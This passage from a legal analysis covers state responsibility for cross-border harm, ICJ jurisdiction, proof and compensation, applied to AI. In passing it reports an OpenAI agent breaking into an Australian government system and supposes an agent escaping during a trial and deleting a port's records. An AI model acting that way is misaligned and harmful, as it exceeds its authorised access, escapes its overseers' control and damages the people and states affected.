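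If a home government presses its company because it fears a claim against itself, state responsibility has had an effect even though no state has paid anything. One example in the survey comes close to this. When a private Canadian company planned to prospect for oil in the Beaufort Sea, near Alaska, the Canadian government promised, before any harm had occurred, to ensure compensation for any damage in the United States that the company's own guarantees did not cover. Among the cases about private firms, this one best supports the settlement view, although it is unclear from the survey whether Canada acted out of fear of a legal claim or for the sake of good relations.

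### The claims that nobody pursued

A claim should have been easier after Chernobyl than after the Sandoz fire, because the Soviet state ran the reactor and, by its own account, did so negligently. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident*, a 1987 law review article, collected the reactions of the first few months. The West German government had to compensate its farmers under its own law, and it demanded that Moscow pay for their losses. The European Parliament made a similar call. The US state of Oregon said it would bill the Soviet Union $73,000 for radiation tests, and an Italian farmer sued for $730 in an Italian court. Swedish officials studied a claim but thought it unlikely to go ahead. No government took a claim to a court or tribunal.

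The obstacles were partly legal. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union had joined no treaty that would settle the matter and had never accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction (*Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*). Among them, Phillip Trimble of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that no rule outside specific treaties made states responsible for cross-border pollution, but Edith Brown Weiss of Georgetown University argued from *Corfu Channel* that the Soviet Union had at least owed its neighbours a timely warning. Malone considered Soviet responsibility certain but enforcement "virtually impossible", and a Library of Congress paper expressed doubt that Moscow would ever reimburse a foreign state. Moscow never did, although governments negotiated new treaties on early warning and emergency assistance within six months of the accident,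 as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) recounts.

Chernobyl also shows why invocations are hard to count. West Germany named the state it blamed and the remedy it wanted, which is most of what an invocation requires. But it brought no proceedings, and a researcher could reasonably classify the demand as a protest.

The gap between demands and legal claims is wider for ransomware. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's data and charge for its release. Many work from countries whose police leave them alone. In May 2021 a group called DarkSide broke into the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries close to half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid the gang about $4.4 million, though American investigators later recovered roughly half of it. President Biden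 said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the criminals appeared to be in Russia and that Russia had some responsibility to deal with them. That July he told President Putin that the United States expected Russia to act against such groups when it received enough information about them.

Biden's demand closely resembled a due diligence standard. UNIDIR explains that, under a 2021 report by UN government experts, a state is expected to take feasible steps against a harmful operation once it knows of the operation or another state has notified it in good faith, but it need not monitor everything on its networks. This norm is voluntary, however, and the United States did not publicly accuse Russia of breaking a legal duty or ask it for compensation. The United States would have struggled to make either claim, because that same year it told the United Nations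 that it had not found the state practice needed to show that due diligence was a general legal obligation.

The political demand may still have had some effect. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another ransomware group, REvil, and an American official said one of them was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The arrests are some evidence that one government can get another to act without invoking the other's responsibility, though they came during a crisis over Ukraine, and Russia may have had other motives.

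Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, writes that states, especially technologically powerful ones, have preferred "ambiguity and silence" on how international law applies to cyber operations. He cites a tally by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, of 119 significant cyber incidents in 2023. None of the nine decisions concerns a cyber operation. This contrast counts against the compliance view but does not refute it, because the tally includes operations by states themselves and does not show which governments were careless.

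### Why injured governments hold back

In these disputes, states paid only for what they had done themselves. When private actors caused the harm, either the company paid or nobody outside the injured country did. So the shortage of judgments on failures of supervision is better explained by states not bringing claims than by states settling them. The sample is small, and these cases became famous because something had gone badly wrong, so they cannot show how often governments take proper care.

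The clearest evidence that states have a motive for not bringing claims comes from Britain, where fallout from Chernobyl had made lambs unfit for sale. In June 1986 the agriculture minister said that the government was considering a claim against the Soviet Union, but hesitated because it might set a precedent for Scandinavian claims over British acid rain. Governments have shown the same caution when negotiating treaties. According to the International Law Commission's survey, France, Britain and the United States, all with large nuclear industries, opposed proposals to add state liability to one of the main treaties on nuclear damage. A government that hopes to develop its own AI companies would have a similar reason not to argue that states are responsible for their AI companies.

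Alliances can also lead states to settle disputes without deciding who is legally responsible. Malone quotes two American lawyers on the hydrogen bomb tests that the United States carried out in the Pacific in 1954. Japan declined to demand an end to the tests, and the United States paid it $2 million without any reference to legal liability. Japan kept its security partner, but the payment did not establish what the United States legally owed. This case again concerned a state's own conduct, but states would be just as reluctant to accuse an ally of supervising a company poorly.

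Even a friendly government with a good case may decide that a claim is not worth the trouble. Suttenberg (2016) concludes that if the German government brought a claim against the French government for clean-up costs after a nuclear accident, it should win, but probably only after years of complicated litigation. Germany could instead bear the remaining costs itself. Weak evidence makes it more attractive not to bring a claim. Malone notes that radiation-related illness may take years to appear and may be impossible to trace to one source. In a ransomware case, most of the proof of what officials knew would be in the country that sheltered the gang.

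It is often simplest for an injured government to go directly to the company. The company may have insurance and foreign customers, and it can start to repair the damage without admitting that any government was at fault. Australia had this option when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government systems, and any state would have it if a foreign AI developer damaged its networks. A government that chooses this option may recover its losses sooner, but then nobody has to establish whether the home government supervised the developer with reasonable care.

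## Which court could hear a claim, how long would it take, and would the loser pay?

A government suing another state needs a court or tribunal with jurisdiction over both. Its own courts can seldom hear the claim, because state immunity generally prevents one country's judges from ruling on how another country's government regulates companies. International courts don't have automatic jurisdiction over states either. Every UN member is a party to the ICJ's statute, for example, but must separately consent to be sued there.

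*Compulsory in Name Only*, an article about Canada's retreat from the court, describes four ways states can consent to the court's jurisdiction (Penny 2026). The main ones are special agreements to submit a single dispute, treaty clauses that send disputes about the treaty to the court (compromissory clauses), and declarations that accept its jurisdiction in advance (under the optional clause). ELAC (2023), an Oxford research institute, notes that a special agreement also defines the scope of the dispute, so either side can insist on leaving a question out.

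A state can also consent after another state sues it, as France did when Djibouti filed a case against it in 2006. According to the International Court of Justice's handbook, since 1978 the court has entered such applications in its list of cases only if the state being sued agrees.

Arbitration also requires consent. States can set up a tribunal for one dispute, as the United States and Canada did for the Trail smelter, and choose the arbitrators, the questions and the law. They can also consent in advance by joining a treaty that requires arbitration, such as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. That is why the Philippines could take China to arbitration even though China refused to take part.

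In the port example, state A could agree to a tribunal after the damage. It might do so if it expected to win, or if it valued good relations with B more than the money at stake. If A refused, B would have to rely on consent A had already given.

### Where the states that host AI developers stand

Iceland accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction under the optional clause on 26 February 2026, bringing the number of states that accept it to 75 (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). That is less than 40 per cent of UN members. Of the 74 declarations in force before Iceland's, Penny counts 58 with at least one substantive reservation, a condition that keeps certain disputes out of court.

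The positions below come mainly from the UN Treaty Collection's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. Canada's newer text is in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*.

| State | Optional clause | Limits that could matter in an AI dispute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ended by a notice of 7 October 1985 | No advance acceptance |
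| China | None; in 1972 Beijing refused to recognise the previous government's acceptance | No advance acceptance |
| France | Ended on 10 January 1974 | No advance acceptance |
| Israel | Ended on 21 November 1985 | No advance acceptance |
| South Korea, United Arab Emirates | None | No advance acceptance |
| United Kingdom | In force (2017) | Six months' warning of any claim; no claims by present or former Commonwealth members |
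| Canada | In force (2023) | Six months' warning of any claim; no claims by Commonwealth members |
| Germany | In force (2008) | No disputes over deployments of armed forces abroad or military use of German territory |
| India | In force (2019) | No claims by present or former Commonwealth members; no disputes connected with hostilities or national security measures |

The United States stopped accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction because of a case it was losing. On 6 April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels, the United States changed its declaration accepting that jurisdiction to exclude disputes with Central American states. The court held that this change came too late, because the United States had promised in its original 1946 declaration to give six months' notice before ending it. The United States announced its complete withdrawal in 1985.

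The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that still has a declaration. It also hosts Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories. The declaration, published on the International Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017) page, excludes any dispute with a country that "is or has been" in the Commonwealth, so Australia, India, Nigeria and Ireland cannot rely on it. Any other state must tell Britain in writing what its claim is, and that it may go to court, at least six months before it files. But Britain may add a reservation at any time, with immediate effect.

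Suppose a system built in London damaged hospitals in Norway. The Norwegian government would have to warn Britain and then wait six months before suing, and during that time Britain could exclude disputes about AI. Penny concludes that the same combination of terms makes Canada's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction "compulsory in name only", and he thinks Britain's declaration probably has no compulsory effect either. Nobody has tested this in court. A sudden exclusion would be embarrassing, and a claimant could argue that it was made in bad faith, but the choice would largely be Britain's. The UK Government's *International Court of Justice* (2017), a statement to Parliament, says that Britain added the notice period after the Marshall Islands sued it over nuclear disarmament and lost on jurisdiction. The new terms wrote Britain's main arguments from that case into the declaration.

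Canada's history suggests that governments narrow their consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction when they expect trouble over a particular activity. In 1970 Canada excluded disputes over fisheries and marine pollution near its coast because it was about to adopt new controls there. Pierre Trudeau, the prime minister, told Parliament that Canada would not litigate vital issues on which the law was "inadequate or non-existent", though he supported the rule of law in general and hoped the exclusion would be temporary. In 1994 Canada added another exclusion two days before a contested fisheries law came into force. When Spain sued over the seizure of a trawler the next year, the ICJ applied the exclusion and never ruled on whether the seizure was lawful. A government could make Trudeau's argument about AI, since there is little settled law on how closely a state must supervise developers.

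Other states would find it harder to block a claim by changing their declarations. Germany can also add reservations with immediate effect, but it does not require six months' warning of a claim, so a claimant could file before Germany had time to react. Poland's 2024 declaration requires the warning, but any change Poland makes takes effect only after six months. That gives a claimant a narrow chance to file first, although Poland excludes disputes about environmental protection, the field in which courts have most often applied due diligence. Iceland's only stated limits concern the law of the sea.

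### Treaties that might reach part of an AI dispute

No treaty lets a state sue the United States or China for careless supervision of AI in general. A claimant would have to fit its dispute into a treaty about something else. Iran did this in 1992, when it used a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce to sue the United States over naval attacks on three oil platforms. The International Court of Justice (1996) allowed part of the claim to proceed, although one judge wrote that the court should have declined the case. The court could consider only whether the attacks had interfered with freedom of commerce between the two countries, and in 2003 it rejected Iran's claim.

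| Treaty | What it could catch | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention (1948) | Failure to prevent a genocide that the killers organised with AI | Must consent to each case | Excluded the court |
| Optional protocol to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) | Failure to protect an embassy's computers and archives | Gave notice of withdrawal in 2018 | Not a party |
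| Montreal Convention on aviation security (1971) | Failure to take practicable steps against sabotage of aircraft or air navigation systems | Bound by the clause | Excluded the court |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) | Failure to prevent pollution, such as an oil spill from a ship steered by AI | Not a party | Bound, with exceptions such as military activities |
| American commercial treaties with states such as Japan and Germany | Damage to a foreign firm's property in the United States, or interference with trade | Bound by the clauses | Not a party |

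Each treaty would cover only part of the port dispute. If the deleted records led to a collision and an oil spill, B could use the law of the sea convention against A for the pollution, but probably not for the lost trade. The aviation convention mainly covers intentional crimes, so it fits a gang that uses an AI system to disrupt air traffic control better than it fits an agent that escapes during a trial. An American commercial treaty might help a Japanese company if an agent wiped its servers in California. It would be much less useful if the servers were in Osaka, because these treaties protect property inside the other country's territory.

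States can also leave a treaty after it has been used to sue them. In 2018 the United States announced that it was ending its treaty with Iran, which Iran had used to bring cases against it, and leaving the protocol on diplomatic disputes, which the Palestinians had used. It had left a similar protocol on consular disputes in 2005.

Newer treaties do little to help a state bring a claim over AI harm. The UN convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, provides for arbitration and then the ICJ, but a state may opt out when it joins. It requires states to criminalize intentional intrusion and help with one another's investigations, which is narrower than a duty to supervise AI developers. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI calls on states to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, so it does not give the ICJ jurisdiction.

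### Sudan v. United Arab Emirates

A reservation to one treaty article can end a case about very serious conduct. On 5 March 2025 Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates (UAE) under the Genocide Convention, alleging that it supported the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. Sudan said the group had murdered Masalit men and boys in West Darfur because of their ethnicity and had systematically targeted women and girls for rape. It wanted the court to order the UAE to do everything in its power to prevent such acts, and eventually to pay for the harm. The UAE denied supporting the group.

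Article IX of the Genocide Convention sends disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). When the UAE joined the convention in 2005, it made a reservation to that article, and neither Sudan nor any other state objected. Sudan later made two arguments against the reservation, which the court describes in its order, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2025). Sudan first argued that the reservation was vague because it left out the article's phrase about a state's responsibility for genocide, so it might not cover cases about the UAE's own responsibility. Sudan also argued that a reservation blocking the court could defeat the purpose of a convention against genocide, which would make it invalid.

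The court rejected both arguments. It found the wording clear because disputes about "interpretation, application and fulfilment" include disputes about a state's responsibility. It also held that the reservation removed only one method of settling disputes and did not change the UAE's duties concerning genocide. The court had applied similar reservations before, including an American one in 1999. The UAE also declined to consent after the filing, so the court had no basis for hearing the case.

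The International Court of Justice voted 14 to 2 to refuse the interim orders Sudan wanted, and 9 to 7 to remove the case from its list, according to its press release *The Court rejects Sudan's Request for the indication of provisional measures* (2025). *Removing Sudan v UAE from the ICJ's General List*, in the Cambridge International Law Journal, reports that many observers found the ruling on jurisdiction "predictable", and examines whether the court should have struck the case out so early. Keeping the case on the list would have given Sudan more time to argue about jurisdiction, but would not have removed the reservation.

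The case ended two months after it began, without any finding on what the UAE had done. The court said it was "deeply concerned" about the suffering in Sudan, and that states remain responsible for breaches even where the court has no jurisdiction. A claim about AI could end the same way, even if there were clear evidence that a government had ignored warnings. The United States can be sued under Article IX only if it consents to the case, and China has excluded the article, so neither would have to answer a genocide claim unless it chose to.

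### When the state at fault is absent

A claimant that cannot sue the developer's home state may look for another defendant. The developer might rent servers in a third state, C, which has accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction. The court can hear a claim against C, but under the rule from the *Monetary Gold* case, it will not decide the claim if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of an absent state that has not consented.

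The rule came out of Britain's attempts to collect the money Albania owed it after *Corfu Channel*. German forces had taken gold from Rome in 1943, and an arbitrator later decided it belonged to Albania. Britain wanted the gold as part payment of its award. Italy claimed it as compensation for a bank Albania had seized, and sued Britain, France and the United States, which controlled the gold. The ICJ could not decide Italy's claim without determining whether Albania had wronged Italy. In 1954 it refused to decide the claim, because Albania's responsibility was the "very subject-matter" of the dispute and Albania had not agreed to take part.

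The rule still allows a claim against one of several states that acted together if the court can judge that state's conduct without first judging the others'. In 1992 the court therefore rejected Australia's argument that Nauru could not sue it alone over phosphate mining because Britain and New Zealand had shared the administration of the island. In 1995, however, it refused to hear Portugal's claim that Australia had wrongly made a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. It would first have had to decide whether Indonesia's presence in East Timor was lawful, and Indonesia had not consented to the court's jurisdiction.

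A due diligence claim against C therefore has to concern C's own conduct. B could argue that C's regulator knew an agent was attacking the port from servers in C and did nothing for ten days. The court could decide that without ruling on A's conduct. It probably could not decide whether C had helped A break A's duty to supervise the company, because it would first have to find A in breach. The same problem would arise if A's intelligence service had run the agent on C's servers and the claim depended on that operation being unlawful. Even a successful claim against C would cover only what C failed to do, and C may have known very little about a system built and tested elsewhere.

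### How long cases take

A court can take years just to decide whether it has jurisdiction when the answer is less obvious than it was in Sudan's case. Compensation often takes even longer, because the court may first decide who was responsible and set the amount later.

| Case | From start to a ruling on responsibility | From start to a fixed sum |
|---|---|---|
| *Trail Smelter* | 3 years | 3 years; the permanent controls took nearly 6 |
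| *Bosnian Genocide* | Nearly 14 years | No money awarded |
| *Armed Activities* | 6 years and 6 months | 22 years and 7 months |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* | 7 years | No money awarded |

*Trail Smelter* looks shorter than it was because the count starts with the 1935 treaty, nearly eight years after the United States first approached Canada. In *Bosnian Genocide* the parties argued for years over whether the court had jurisdiction, partly because it was unclear whether Yugoslavia was still a UN member after the country broke up. In *Ukraine v. Russia* the court took almost three years to dismiss Russia's objections to jurisdiction.

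The longest delay in *Armed Activities* came after Congo had won. In 2005 the court left the two governments to negotiate compensation. They did not agree, and Congo returned to the court ten years later. The court then had to assess deaths, looting and lost minerals from a war that had ended more than a decade earlier. A claimant in an AI case could face a similar problem, since the company might have replaced or deleted the system before the first hearing.

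*Ukraine v. Russia*, the quickest of the three ICJ cases to finish, took seven years. By comparison, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimated that the length of tasks leading AI models complete 80% of the time doubles roughly every four months.

Two governments that want a quick answer can avoid some of this delay by setting short deadlines in a special agreement or limiting the arbitration to a few questions. But most of the slow cases involve a defendant that never wanted the case heard, and a state accused of failing to control an AI developer might well be unwilling too.

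### Whether the loser pays

After the ICJ awarded Britain £843,947 in *Corfu Channel*, Albania took 47 years to pay. Its communist government refused to hand over the money, and the ICJ's decision in *Monetary Gold* prevented Britain from taking disputed gold instead. The two countries settled only after communist rule ended. Under their 1992 agreement, Albania paid $2 million in 1996 and Britain released its share of the gold. By then, inflation had destroyed most of the award's value.

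Uganda, by contrast, has begun to pay. It owed Congo $325 million, made up of $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources (UN News, 2022). That was about 3 per cent of the $11 billion Congo had asked for. *Armed activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a journal article on the judgment, describes a schedule of five yearly instalments of $65 million, from September 2022 to September 2026. Uganda's finance ministry confirmed the first payment, according to The National Interest's *Uganda Begins Paying $325 Million in Congo War Reparations*.

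The victims still had to wait. The Guardian Nigeria's *Uganda makes first damages payment over Congo War* reports that the money went into a provisional justice ministry account, and that nobody could use it until a special compensation fund was working. It also reports that Uganda called the ruling unjust and incorrect. Uganda paid anyway, which is good evidence that a judgment can get a reluctant government to pay, although relations between the two countries were improving and their armies had begun a joint operation against a militia.

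The United States never paid Nicaragua. It stopped taking part in the proceedings in January 1985, after the ICJ ruled that it could hear the case. In June 1986 the court held that the United States had broken international law through its own acts, including laying mines off Nicaraguan ports and arming the rebels, and that it owed compensation, with the amount to be decided later. Under the UN Charter, a state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to act if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua did so, and in October 1986 eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, but the United States vetoed it. A new Nicaraguan government that wanted better relations with Washington dropped the case in 1991, before the court set an amount.

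China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom have the same veto. The Security Council therefore cannot enforce a judgment against any of the countries with the largest AI developers unless that country allows it.

*Nicaragua* is the best-known case of defiance, but it is not typical. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, built on an earlier survey of cases since 1987 to review what states had done after recent judgments, and found that almost all of the decisions had led to substantial, if imperfect, compliance. On this view, the court is slow and has no enforcement arm, but most losing governments eventually comply. They may want to use the court themselves one day, or they may think leaving the dispute open is worse than accepting the judgment.

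Posner and Yoo (2005) were more sceptical in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, finding that states complied more often when both sides had agreed to bring the particular dispute than when one had sued the other on the basis of earlier consent. *Nicaragua* fits that finding, though Uganda's payment counts against it. Such comparisons rest on few cases, and researchers can disagree about whether late or partial performance counts as compliance.

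A high rate of compliance also offers only limited reassurance. Many ICJ judgments concern borders and maritime boundaries, where both governments may care more about settling the line than about exactly where it falls. And a state that would refuse to obey an important judgment can usually avoid the case by withholding its consent, which keeps the case out of the compliance statistics. The United States and China have mostly withheld theirs, so the record of states such as Uganda is weak evidence of what either would do if it lost a case about AI.

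## What would an injured state have to prove?

Once an injured state finds a court with jurisdiction, it must show where the harm came from, what the government there knew, what that government could reasonably have done but didn't, and that the harm was significant. To recover money, it must also link its loss to the government's failure to act. The ICJ requires stronger proof for graver accusations. In *Bosnian Genocide*, it required fully conclusive evidence that Serbia had itself committed genocide, but only a high level of certainty, suited to the seriousness of the charge, that Serbia had failed to prevent it.

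### The source of the harm

The claimant has to connect the damage to something within the other state's territory or control, but it does not have to identify who caused it. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania suggested that the British destroyers might have hit stray mines from old minefields. The International Court of Justice (1949) ruled this out because British minesweepers had cut 22 moored mines in the same part of the channel three weeks after the explosions, and the court's experts found that only mines of that kind could have done the damage. Britain also tried to prove that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. Its witness said he had watched crews load mines in a Yugoslav port, but the court held that such a serious charge required more certainty.

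Unlike a moored mine, which stays in place, an AI agent can work through rented servers in several countries. The address an attack comes from identifies a server, which may reveal nothing about the model or its developer. If someone runs a copy of the model on a private computer, the developer may have no record of it.

An injured state might be tempted to break into foreign servers to collect the evidence itself. Britain did something similar when it swept the channel without Albania's permission. The court relied on what the sweep had found, but also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty.

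### What the government knew

In *Corfu Channel*, Albania's control over its waters was not enough to prove that it knew about the mines there or to shift the burden of proof. But because a government can't easily investigate inside another country, the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

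Much of the evidence came from Albania's own conduct. Its diplomatic notes showed that it was watching the channel closely, and an officer testified that lookouts had orders to report every movement there. When it learned of the minefield, it protested about the British sweep but not about the mines. The court also sent experts to test what the lookouts could have seen. On a moonless night in January 1949, observers at one lookout post first sighted a blacked-out motor ship at 570 metres, and clearly saw and heard it. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and passed within about 500 metres of the coast.

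*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment on the judgment, concluded that the more generous approach to evidence had "the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". That is a fair description, although Albania made Britain's task easier by watching the channel so closely. The case would have been harder to prove against a government that had posted no lookouts.

In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice (2007) partly closed that gap. It held that a state could break its duty to prevent genocide if it was aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious danger that genocide would occur. The court noted that Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, had raised concerns about Srebrenica with President Slobodan Milošević in Belgrade on 14 July 1995. It did not require proof that the Belgrade authorities knew of the decision to kill the men.

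The UN expert group's 2021 wording on cyber operations, which UNIDIR quotes, is narrower because the state must know of an act in progress or have been notified of it in good faith. A prompt written warning with technical details is therefore one of the most useful things an injured state can produce, but an AI agent might finish its work before anyone sends one.

The difference between the two tests could decide an AI case. Suppose a regulator receives results showing that an unreleased model can break into port networks. Knowing of this serious danger could be enough to require the regulator to act under a test like the one in *Bosnian Genocide*. The cyber wording might not require it to act, because it does not know of any operation under way.

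### Which governments accept the duty in cyberspace

The expert group's norm is voluntary, so a state that relies on a general cyber duty must also show that the duty is binding under international law. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), which draws on a Chatham House discussion, compares governments' published positions.

| Position in 2023 | Governments named |
|---|---|
| Due diligence is binding in cyberspace | Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland |
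| No binding duty, or not enough state practice to establish one | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
| Undecided | Canada |

The article counts more than 25 states in total that treated the duty as binding, and lists China in neither group. The African Union also supported the duty in 2024, in a common position that describes due diligence as an obligation.

The states that accept the duty mostly rely on *Corfu Channel*. Sceptics answer that Albania's lawyers accepted that it would have been responsible if it had known about the mines in time to warn shipping, so the court did not have to examine how far the duty extended. The case also concerned ships' established right to pass through the channel. In 2007 the court expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent others from breaking international law.

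Britain also argues that governments would not have called due diligence a voluntary norm if they already thought it was law. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because governments that disagree about the law can still agree on a voluntary text. The pollution cases offer little help as an alternative, because *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* reports that only Costa Rica and Norway had based their positions on the rule against transboundary harm.

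A government's published position on the duty matters most when that government is the defendant. Germany would find it awkward to deny a duty it has publicly accepted, and it has also accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance under the court's optional clause. The United States does not accept the duty or the court's jurisdiction in advance. Britain still accepts the court's jurisdiction under the optional clause but rejects the duty, so a claimant would have to persuade the court that the duty binds Britain anyway.

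### What a careful government would have done

Under the Genocide Convention, a state has to use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide. The ICJ judged Serbia by its capacity to influence the killers, which depended on distance, its political, military and financial links with them, and what international law allowed it to do. A government has a great deal of influence over an AI developer with offices in its capital, but much less over people abroad who have downloaded the developer's model.

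It is harder to say what a government should do with that influence, because national rules on AI differ so much. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, while the US Congress has passed no equivalent law. A court could hold a government to its own laws, to what other governments do, or to an international minimum standard.

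Judging governments by their own laws would be simple but would reward those that had legislated least. The *Alabama* arbitrators rejected Britain's argument that gaps in its own law excused it. Comparing governments with one another works better once their practices have begun to converge. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ found that environmental impact assessments had become so widely accepted that international law required one before any industrial project that might do significant harm across a border. But it let each state decide what the assessment should contain.

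A court might treat AI the same way. It could find a government careless for allowing the release of a powerful model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities, and the court would not have to specify which tests were necessary. If leading companies already ran such tests, the government would struggle to argue that requiring them was unreasonable. The claimant would still have to show that such testing was good practice at the time.

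### Proving that it did not do it

Courts find a breach most easily when a government did nothing. Albanian lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, yet nobody warned the ships. Serbia could not show that it had tried to prevent the killing at Srebrenica. Most governments that host AI developers will have done something, such as publishing guidance or setting up a testing institute, so the argument will be about whether they did enough.

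The best evidence will usually be in the defendant's own files. The International Court of Justice can ask a state for documents but cannot force it to hand them over. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia supplied records of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and the court declined Bosnia's request to demand complete copies. Ahmed Mahiou, the judge Bosnia had appointed, wrote in dissent that the court had a "timorous, questionable view of its role in the evidentiary process", according to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). A government asked for a regulator's files on an AI company could cite trade secrets as well as national security to justify withholding them.

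### Whether the harm was significant

A state can prove that some harm crossed the border and still fail to prove that the harm was significant. In 2015 the ICJ considered Nicaragua's complaint that soil from a road in Costa Rica was washing into the San Juan River. The road accounted for at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment, and the court found that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

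An attack that shuts down a hospital would almost certainly be serious enough. It is less clear how a court would treat copied files, or an AI-run fraud that takes small sums from thousands of people. Kreuzer would count both non-physical and cumulative harm, and he treats economic damage as an emerging category of significant cyber harm. If a court refused to add small losses together, a government could tolerate a very profitable fraud without owing anything to the states whose citizens lost the money.

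### Linking the loss to the government's failure

To recover money, a claimant has to show what would have happened if the government had acted properly. *Bosnian Genocide* shows how hard this can be. To decide whether Serbia had broken its duty, though, the ICJ did not need to know whether Serbia's best efforts would have stopped the massacre. The court added that several states acting together might succeed where one would fail.

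The same question was decisive for compensation. Because the court could not answer it with sufficient certainty, it awarded Bosnia only a declaration, the form of satisfaction Bosnia had itself suggested for this breach.

One critic, whose article the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database* summarises, found the reasoning contradictory and thought the court should have found a way to compensate the victims' heirs. The ruling uncomfortably implies that a government may owe less when the people it fails to restrain are more determined. But full compensation might have made Serbia pay for deaths it could not have prevented. Some national courts avoid choosing between full compensation and none by compensating for a lost chance of avoiding harm, but the ICJ did not do so.

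In its *Judgment of 9 February 2022*, the International Court of Justice (2022) was more flexible towards Congo. It still required a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between breach and loss, but held that the test may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury. Because Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri, it had to show that its failures had not caused a particular injury there, which was nearly the reverse of what Bosnia had faced. Outside Ituri, Congo could not recover compensation for the acts of rebel groups that Uganda neither controlled nor had a duty to restrain.

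The court also accepted that nobody could calculate the losses exactly. Congo had claimed for 180,000 civilian deaths, but the court thought the evidence pointed to between 10,000 and 15,000. It awarded a single "global sum" for all harm to people, based on the "range of possibilities indicated by evidence", as quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. This leniency also has a disadvantage for claimants. According to Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million*, a law firm's note on the case, the amount reflects the uncertainty that comes with a lower standard of proof.

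An AI claim would probably look more like Bosnia's than Congo's. The court called global sums exceptional and used them after a long war with many victims. Also, a government that regulates a company does not control it the way an army controls occupied territory. A claimant could argue that the burden of proof should shift because only the host state can see the regulator's files, but *Corfu Channel* supports easier proof in that situation, not a reversed burden.

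Causation is easier to prove when the step the state failed to take was simple. In the port example, in which state A left B's warnings unanswered for ten days, A could have ordered the company to stop the agent on the first evening, so B could claim most of the damage after that point. B would have much more trouble proving that better inspections in the spring would have prevented the escape, because it would have to show what the inspectors would have found and whether the company could have fixed it, possibly without access to the version of the model that escaped.

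### Putting a figure on the loss

Once an injured state has established causation, it can win compensation even if the damage has no exact market value. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2018), the ICJ set compensation for environmental damage for the first time. Nicaragua had dug channels through a wetland in Costa Rican territory and felled nearly 300 trees. Costa Rica valued timber, biodiversity and other benefits separately and claimed about $2.9 million for their loss. The court instead assessed the wetland as a whole and awarded $120,000, plus $2,708 for restoration. Including Costa Rica's expenses and interest, the award totaled about $379,000 of the $6.7 million claimed.

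That case concerned Nicaragua's own actions, so Costa Rica did not have to prove a failure of supervision. In an AI case too, a court may accept that a loss is real and still value it at a small fraction of the claim. Some AI losses, such as damage to a port with repair bills and trading records, should be easier to value than damage to a wetland. Damage to a whole economy is harder to prove. IDSA's *International Law Matters*, a commentary from an Indian research institute, reports that the court dismissed Congo's claim for macroeconomic damage for lack of evidence.

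The International Law Commission's current work on compensation began with a March 2026 report by its Special Rapporteur on the subject, Mārtiņš Paparinskis. In the debate that July, Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, argued that causation and valuation should depend on the obligation broken. He noted that the ICJ took a similar view of causation in its 2025 climate opinion. He also warned against treating forecasts of future profits, which investment tribunals often use, as the normal way to value a loss.

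When proceedings are long, interest can exceed the original damage. Oyarzábal cites an investment case against Costa Rica in which 22 years of interest raised the award for property worth $4.15 million to about $16 million. He supports Paparinskis's proposal for a safeguard against "crippling compensation". This could matter greatly after an AI disaster, because the losses might exceed what the responsible state could pay. The safeguard would protect that state's population but leave victims to bear more of the losses.

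### A model that passes through three countries

Suppose a company in state A releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, for anyone to download. A firm in state B removes the safeguards and offers the modified version online. A criminal in state C uses it to break into hospital networks in state D. D can bring a claim against A, B or C only for what that state's own government failed to do.

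| State | Its part in the harm | Useful records held there | Where the chain may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer releases the weights | Safety tests, correspondence with the regulator | The firm in B removed the safeguards |
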